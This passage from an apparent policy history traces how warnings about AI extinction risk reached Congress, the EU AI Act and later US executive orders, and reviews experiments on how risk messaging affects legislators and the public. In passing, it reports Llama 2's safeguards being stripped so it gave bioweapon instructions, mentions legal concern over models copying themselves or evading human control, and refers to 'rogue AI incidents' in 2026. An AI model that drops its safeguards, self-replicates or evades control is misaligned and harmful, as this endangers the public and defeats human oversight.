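The evening before the hearing, Altman also demonstrated ChatGPT to about 60 members of the House of Representatives at a private dinner. Newspapers gave far more space to his testimony, but more legislators probably got to question him at the dinner.

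In July the same subcommittee heard from Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei. By then senators could hear the alignment argument from the people who had developed it, rather than through journalists or podcast hosts. In September Blumenthal and Hawley published a plan that included licences, an independent regulator and legal liability for AI companies, but Congress did not pass it.

### Schumer's guest lists

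Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow and too shallow for AI, so between September and December 2023 he held nine closed meetings, which he called Insight Forums. More than 150 guests attended.

The first, on 13 September, attracted the most attention because its guests included Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman, Bill Gates, and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Union leaders, civil rights campaigners and Deborah Raji, a researcher who had worked with Buolamwini, also attended. More than 60 senators listened but could not ask questions aloud. Hawley stayed away and compared the event to a cocktail party for big technology companies.

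Tristan Harris also attended. According to *The Washington Post*, he said that his centre had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 model, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that people could already find such instructions online. When Schumer asked whether the government should play a part in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand. This showed only limited agreement, because he had not asked what the government should do. Afterwards, Musk warned reporters of a risk to civilisation.

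Most of the later forums were about nearer concerns, such as work, elections, privacy and copyright. Only the eighth, which Schumer's office titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", was about existential risk. The speakers included Russell, Bengio and Malo Bourgon, the head of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Sceptics also spoke, including Andrew Ng and an analyst from ITIF, the think tank that had mocked AI "alarmists" with its Luddite Award nearly eight years earlier.

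The guest lists therefore gave existential risk one of nine places on the Senate's agenda. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap based on the forums. Its most definite proposal was to raise spending on AI research outside defence to at least $32 billion a year. It left most questions of regulation to committees and did not call for a licensing agency. Schumer seems to have left the forums more worried about the US falling behind in AI than about people losing control of it.

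### The funded fellows

In October 2023, Bordelon had offered a rival account of Congress's interest. He described in *Politico* a network of AI advisers in Washington whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy. Many had arrived through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new non-profit that places people with technical knowledge in government. Its fellows were working in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two congressional committees with major roles in AI policy.

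The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes the same programme more kindly, as a response to Congress's long-standing difficulty in understanding new technology. Congress had struggled with social media and the gig economy, and few of its staff knew much about AI. Horizon trained people who did, most with a background in AI or biotechnology, and helped them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, committees, departments and think tanks. Open Philanthropy provided the first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

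Critics told Bordelon that the fellows would steer Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from bias and other present harms. They also suspected that licences for powerful models would protect companies that were already ahead, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to the foundation or its donors.

Open Philanthropy replied that it had taken no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows, even in the early months when it paid their salaries directly, and that Horizon was a separate organisation. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered on the fellows' behalf. He said that Horizon did not choose people for their belief in long-term risks, and that the offices where they worked decided what they worked on.

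Both replies could be accurate without settling the matter. Placing experts on AI and biological weapons in an office is likely to make it spend more time on those subjects, whatever each fellow believes, and a foundation that pays for the experts can expect this. Ezra Klein had recommended much the same method for newsrooms. But Bordelon's evidence only showed where the fellows worked. He did not identify a bill whose text they had changed, and Congress passed no major law on AI safety that year or the next, so there was little for them to have shaped.

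Their influence is also hard to separate from other people's. The Washington Examiner noted that effective altruists and national security hawks both tend to favour restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. If a fellow drafts a proposal for such restrictions and a hawkish senator adopts it, the fellow may have persuaded the senator, or the senator may have wanted the restrictions already.

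Open Philanthropy was not the only funder. That December Bordelon reported on another group of AI fellows in Senate offices, whose programme had support from Microsoft, Google and other technology companies. Those companies had their own views on what Congress should do, mostly about issues other than extinction.

### Two traces in Brussels

When the warnings came, the European Union already had a draft law, the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. The draft set rules according to a system's purpose. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as sorting job applications or writing poems.

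On 17 April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament published an answer to the pause letter. They included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act. The twelve disagreed with some of the letter's more alarmist statements but shared its view that very powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They promised rules for such models within the act, and asked Biden and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen to hold a summit.

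In June, Parliament adopted its version of the act, which included duties for the makers of foundation models. Work on these rules had begun before the letter. EU governments had been arguing about general-purpose AI since late 2021, and their joint position of December 2022 covered it. Benifei and Tudorache were circulating their own proposals by mid-March, before the letter was public. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, had been lobbying in Brussels for such rules since 2021, so any of its ideas that got into the act could have come from that lobbying rather than from newspaper coverage.

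Parliament's text also reflected longstanding European concerns. Parliament asked companies to reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to disclose copyrighted material in their training data. The letter probably helped Benifei and Tudorache show colleagues that the subject was urgent, which would be a modest form of agenda-setting.

Companies were also lobbying, and their positions did not always match their warnings. In June 2023, *Time* reported that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk.

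Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to Parliament on 13 September, the day of Schumer's first forum. She used it to argue for an international panel on AI like the one on climate change, and she presented the AI Act as a model for the world. But Parliament had voted on the Act three months earlier, and her Commission was not united on the risk. In June its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, had told the BBC that the risk of extinction might exist but was probably small, and that discrimination worried her more.

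The quotation could only have affected the last round of bargaining between Parliament, governments and the Commission. During that round, in November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct, to protect young European companies such as Mistral, in Paris. Three of the largest member states would hardly have asked for weaker rules then if their leaders had taken the extinction statement as literally as von der Leyen's speech implied.

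They did not get their way. The final act places extra duties on the makers of models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Those makers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report accidents and protect the models from theft.

The preamble lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified. One is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which comes word for word from the Bletchley declaration. Another is models that make copies of themselves, which it describes in nearly the same words as the companies' promises to the White House that July. The alignment argument did enter European law, but the drafters seem to have copied the wording from other governments' documents rather than from the MEPs' letter or von der Leyen's speech.

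### After Biden

Donald Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, and he did so on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order had lasted 448 days, and the final instructions on labelling, a subject Biden's aides said he cared about very much, were not due for another five months.

In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, blamed the public's mistrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors in effective altruism, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. As evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39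 percent in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported nonpartisan work on AI's risks because it wanted the benefits too, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concern. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the more useful objection that most Americans who dislike AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the donors were paying to spread. The poll cannot settle the dispute, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides the amount Dustin Moskovitz spends in each. Sacks also complained of warnings about "Godlike" AI, a phrase best known from an essay by Ian Hogarth, who was an AI investor.

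The same administration later moved partway back towards testing. In May 2026 officials had prepared an order that would let companies volunteer their most advanced models for security checks up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. Trump called off the signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

He signed a weaker version on 2 June. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) cuts the period to 30 days and provides that the section does not authorise compulsory licences. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. The test does not cover biological weapons, and the order does not mention self-replication or the evasion of human control.

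## What do experiments show about the effect of AI stories on legislators and the public?

Only one experiment seems to have tested how legislators respond to messages about AI. It took place in late 2021 and measured whether their offices clicked on links and signed up for a webinar. Experiments on the public are more common, and they suggest that a few headlines or a short video can make people think extinction is more likely, at least for the next few minutes. The largest found no consistent sign that people then worried less about present harms.

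### An email to every state legislator

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. The emails contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, only a description of the think tank and a link to its website. Each of these three types had two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics.

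One story was about the face-recognition error behind Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, which *The New York Times* had reported the year before. Another was about growing competition between the United States and China. The experiment therefore came close to testing what happens when someone emails a legislator a newspaper story.

The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff write on a London School of Economics blog that they measured engagement by whether the recipient clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Engagement was 34 percent higher with a story than in the control group, and 28 percent higher with expert information. They treat the two as equally effective, a result that surprised them because governments put so much effort into recruiting technical experts.

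Those percentages are hard to interpret without the control group's engagement rate, which neither the paper's abstract nor the blog post gives. If each type of email went to about 2,400 offices and 10 percent of the control group engaged, a 34 percent rise would mean about 80 more offices. If only 2 percent engaged, it would mean about 16 more.

The ethical and economic versions did equally well, and the ethical one did so with both parties. Schiff and Schiff had not expected this either, because so much official talk about AI was about innovation. Offices in legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed an AI law. *How new issues become polarized* (2026) reports that states considered more than 150 pieces of legislation on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022.

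Clicking a link is weak evidence of how a legislator would vote. An aide may have opened the link, or a sceptic may have opened it to see what the think tank was doing. The control email offered little more than a website, so some of the difference may reflect how appealing the links were. Attending a webinar takes more commitment than clicking, but the headline percentages combine the two.

Interest can also turn into opposition. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that advocates' messages about early childcare could weaken state legislators' support for the policies the messages promoted. Schiff and Schiff could not have detected such an effect because they did not ask anyone's opinion of a bill.

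The political scientist Adam Zelizer used a more demanding measure, which he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. While working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four real bills, chosen at random from a set of 16. This let him compare the positions of legislators briefed on a bill with those of legislators who were not. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI.

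Schiff and Schiff's main example stories were about a wrongful arrest and a rivalry with China, and they sent their emails a year before ChatGPT came out. Their results are consistent with the later success of those two framings in law, but cannot show how a legislator would have reacted to Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment.

### Did Congress follow the public?

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) looked for influence without an experiment. He collected 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify framings of AI as a matter of innovation, ethics, or competition with other countries. A message could contain more than one framing.

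He then counted the messages for each week. Interest in AI was growing everywhere, so comparing the totals would have made any two groups look connected. His first model adjusted for long-term trends and for the tendency of busy weeks to follow one another. He used it to test whether Congress sent unusually many messages in the same weeks as the public did. The table shows how much congressional messaging rose with a large increase (one standard deviation) in messages from the public or articles in the *Times*.

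| Framing | When the public posted more | When the *Times* published more |
|---|---|---|
| All messages about AI | 22.4% | 13.1% |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| Ethics | 13.1%, could be chance | 13.6%, could be chance |
| Competition | 3.7%, could be chance | 3.7%, could be chance |

This model cannot show who moved first within a week, so Schiff built a second one that used the previous two weeks of messages from all three groups to predict later ones. The public's earlier posts accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress had no detectable effect on the public. The *Times* seemed to have a smaller effect on Congress, but this could have been due to chance.

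Schiff wanted to know whether politicians listened to the public especially on ethics, where ordinary people have the most at stake, but he found no sign that they did. Ethics grew from almost none of Congress's messages about AI to about half of them in three years, while its share of the public's messages rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Members of Congress must have picked up their interest in ethics somewhere else. In his earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), Schiff concluded that experts were still the main influence on the American agenda.

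The effects are small in absolute terms. A rise of 22.4 percent is about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. The percentage may also be too high. Schiff calculated it from an average of 6.66 congressional tweets a week, but 1,477 tweets in three years is more than nine a week, which would make the rise about 16 percent.

"The public" here also means people who put #AI in their tweets. Many of them probably worked in technology or were promoting a product, which would explain why they wrote so much more about innovation than ethics. The keyword lists also matched longer texts too easily. By the end of 2019, they flagged ethics in more than 90 percent of the *Times*'s AI articles, whereas coders for Chuan and colleagues, who read a sample of articles, found it in 27 percent of those from 2018.

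Outside events are a bigger problem. When Donald Trump launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019, legislators, companies and reporters all had a reason to write about AI that week. Schiff says he could not rule out such events, though he doubts that many others mattered. He also estimated that the *Times* affected ethical messages about as much as messages in general, but there were too few ethical messages to be confident in that estimate.

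Schiff's data stop three years before ChatGPT, and he did not track existential risk separately. The pattern he found for AI may not hold for other subjects. He cites a study of 100 policy topics in which the general public did not lead Congress at all. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that state legislators follow national politicians as well as people in their own states, and politically engaged partisans most of all.

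### Before and after a news story

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns to raise awareness of existential risk, has tested how real news coverage of the subject affects people's views. In December 2022 it recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Participants named the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. They then read an article or watched a video about the danger and answered again.

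The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. About 40 percent of participants moved AI up their list or added it, and this share ranged from 26 to 64 percent across individual articles and videos. Videos raised the estimate more than articles did.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test on 350 Americans with seven new items, 50 people for each. Yudkowsky's *Time* essay raised the average estimate most, by 11 percentage points. Interviews with Stuart Russell on CNN and Gary Marcus on CNBC each raised it by about 9 points. An article from *The Economist* led 52 percent of people to add AI to their list or move it up, the highest share for any item, compared with about 30 percent for two items from Fox News.

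The organisation suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, since more than 80 percent of participants had some trust in *The Economist* and fewer than two thirds trusted Fox. But the items differed in content, length and speaker as well as outlet. Researchers would have to show people the same article under different outlets' names to test the effect of trust properly.

The April participants also answered questions about the pause that the Future of Life Institute had just called for. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, the share who thought laboratories should stop for six months rose from 24 to 39 percent. Support for a government ban if the laboratories refused rose from 22 to 35 percent.

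These are large changes for a few minutes of reading or viewing, whereas news had almost no effect on policy preferences in the German experiments with Focus Online. Less settled views on AI may explain part of the difference. But the German researchers compared people who had read different things, while the Observatory had no control group and asked the same people the same questions a few minutes apart. Participants who have just watched a video about AI killing everyone can easily guess which answers the researcher wants.

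The scoring also favoured a positive result, because it counted anyone who moved AI up the list as more aware and anyone who moved it down as unchanged. Even if people had answered carelessly both times, some would have looked persuaded. The averages do not have this flaw, because rises and falls can cancel out.

Neither test followed up with participants to see whether any effect lasted. The Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such an effect lasted, but in different participants. A commenter on the Observatory's results also warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, which makes them a poor sample of the public, though perhaps a somewhat better one of legislators' staff.

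The organisation running the tests wanted the messages to work, but it published some unflattering results. One of the two *Time* articles it tested was by its own director, Otto Barten, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. That article raised the average estimate by only about 4 points, and nothing else in the test raised it by less.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a master's study at Oxford, compares how 1,200 Americans responded to messages with different emotional appeals. Fear and a believable message made people see more risk. Their support for regulation seemed to depend even more on whether they believed it would work than on fear.

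### What people say when nobody mentions AI

The Observatory has kept asking Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction, without mentioning AI. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share who included it:

| Survey | Named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

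The increase between the first two surveys is probably real, and it followed ChatGPT, the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay. But Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement both came after the April 2023 survey, and a year later the figure was only three points higher, which could easily be chance in surveys of about 300 people. The month of heaviest coverage seems to have had little lasting effect on what people thought of unprompted. The figure rose more steeply later, when AI systems were far more capable. The Observatory thinks both their greater capability and the rogue AI incidents in the summer of 2026 contributed.

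Commenters on *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* criticized the question, pointing out that people may know the argument about AI but think other dangers more likely, and that two people who both list AI may disagree completely about how likely extinction is. The Observatory calls its method rough and does not think the 34 percent means much by itself.

Asking people whether they agree with a warning produces much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) brings together three surveys that used the wording of the extinction statement. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. In 2024, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, 93 percent of 89 people agreed before and 96 percent agreed afterwards. Because most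 of the audience already agreed, the event could hardly have raised the total, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent.

The voters' 70 percent and the Observatory's 12 to 15 percent are compatible, because many people will endorse a serious-sounding warning when a pollster reads it to them, but few think of the danger unprompted. Another American poll, by Rethink Priorities, similarly found that far more people supported measures to restrain AI than opposed them, yet they worried about AI only a little and rarely chose it as a top threat to humanity. Most voters agreed with the extinction statement, but a politician could still have little reason to expect their votes to depend on it.

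### The charge of distraction

By the summer of 2023 many researchers and campaigners were arguing that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. In June an editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said that an "adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problems regulation needed to solve. In October Joy Buolamwini warned that treating hypothetical harms as more important than present ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

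The argument is strongest when it concerns people with limited time or money, since a committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation can fund only so many projects. People also take cues from one another about what to discuss, so a dramatic subject can push out duller ones without anybody deciding to drop them. If officials spend a year designing tests for future models, companies can keep selling their existing hiring and policing software, which would suit them even if their leaders sincerely believed the warnings.

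Some critics were skeptical of prominent warnings about AI. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial intelligence and the ever receding horizon of the future* noted that Altman signed the extinction statement shortly after suggesting that European rules might force OpenAI to leave the EU. Those rules dealt with copyright, privacy and police use of AI. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in CJR, compared AI executives to *Scooby-Doo* villains who shout about a monster so that nobody notices what they are doing. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, complained of "sci-fi dressed up as science" after Hinton's warnings, although experts had been describing real harms for years.

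Before ChatGPT was released, one expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that the books by Tegmark and Bostrom had "wonderful stories" in them, which made superintelligence very easy to talk about but did not make it the greatest risk.

Besides her point about people's attention, Whittaker told Context that the technology industry had too much influence over attempts to regulate it, and that good rules would come only from pressure by those most at risk of harm. In a speech in Berlin that June, she said there was no evidence that a malevolent superintelligence was close or ever would be. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, noted that the investor Marc Andreessen was attacking the same warnings that week. Andreessen called them unscientific and thought the proposed rules could protect a cartel of approved companies, but he wanted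 everyone to build AI as fast as possible. So ending the talk of extinction might not have led to stricter rules on anything else.

Defenders of the warnings replied in different ways. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, accused *Nature* of failing to consider what would happen if it were wrong, which an influential journal should do before telling people to ignore a danger. That possibility is a good reason to study existential risk, but it does not refute the charge of distraction, because a real danger can still take attention from another one. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that people should discuss both current and existential risks, and that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent the larger ones.

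According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers. It listed cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, but not biased algorithms. Researchers who study discrimination could therefore be overlooked even when policymakers were not focused on extinction.

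### Three experiments on headlines

Hardly anyone on either side had tested the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

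Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real, but they used ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

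If extinction headlines distract ordinary readers from present harms, people who saw those headlines should have become less worried about present harms than people who read nothing. The table gives the difference between these two groups. Capability ratings use a five-point scale, and the other ratings use a ten-point scale.

| Rating | First test | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (first experiment) | +0.25 |
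| AI's capability to cause present harms | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

People who read the extinction headlines thought AI was more capable of catastrophe. If anything, they also thought it was slightly more capable of causing present harms. The exception, shown in the last row, is that the extinction headlines in the second experiment made present harms seem less serious by 0.42 points, as the critics had predicted.

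Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so they adjusted for this. Both effects in the first row remained significant after the adjustment, as did the 0.18. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold, and in the larger third experiment the difference went slightly the other way. The fall was probably a fluke, although a small effect that appears only sometimes remains possible.

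People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks did "not automatically" take attention away from present problems.

"Automatically" is a sensible qualification, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage. Someone using a rating scale can also give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a minister with limited time has to choose between them. Some of the experiments also asked people to rank risks or sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but the published article bases its conclusion on the ratings.

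### Searches, grants and summits

Evidence from outside the laboratory also gives the critics little support. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the wave of warnings. So were searches for Whittaker and the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded to study AI's effects on society. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who criticises exaggerated claims about AI, all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around that time.

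However, interest in AI as a whole was growing, which may have increased searches on all these topics. After allowing for that, weeks with more searches about existential risk had somewhat more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, and somewhat fewer about copyright. Most of the other people and subjects showed no clear relationship. This is weak evidence, because some other event could have caused both kinds of search.

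Funding also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave the institute that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. On 1 November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, without saying how quickly they would spend it. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. The grants are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but a slower shift would not yet have been visible.

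Legislators also kept working on present harms. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on issues such as privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes. Biden's executive order covered discrimination and fraud as well as weapons, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive".

This evidence shows that attention to present harms grew, but not how much it would have grown if nobody had mentioned extinction. For the same reason, it is hard to judge the critics' best example, the Bletchley summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, so one subject displaces another. But the British government said that other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation, and Sunak might not have held a summit at all without the warnings about extinction.

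The headline experiments cannot settle whether concern about existential risk draws policymakers' attention away from present harms, because their participants did not have to plan a summit or run a committee. In a more direct test, modeled on Zelizer's, researchers could brief a random group of legislators on existential risk, then compare how many hearings, questions and bills the briefed and unbriefed legislators devoted to present harms over the following year.
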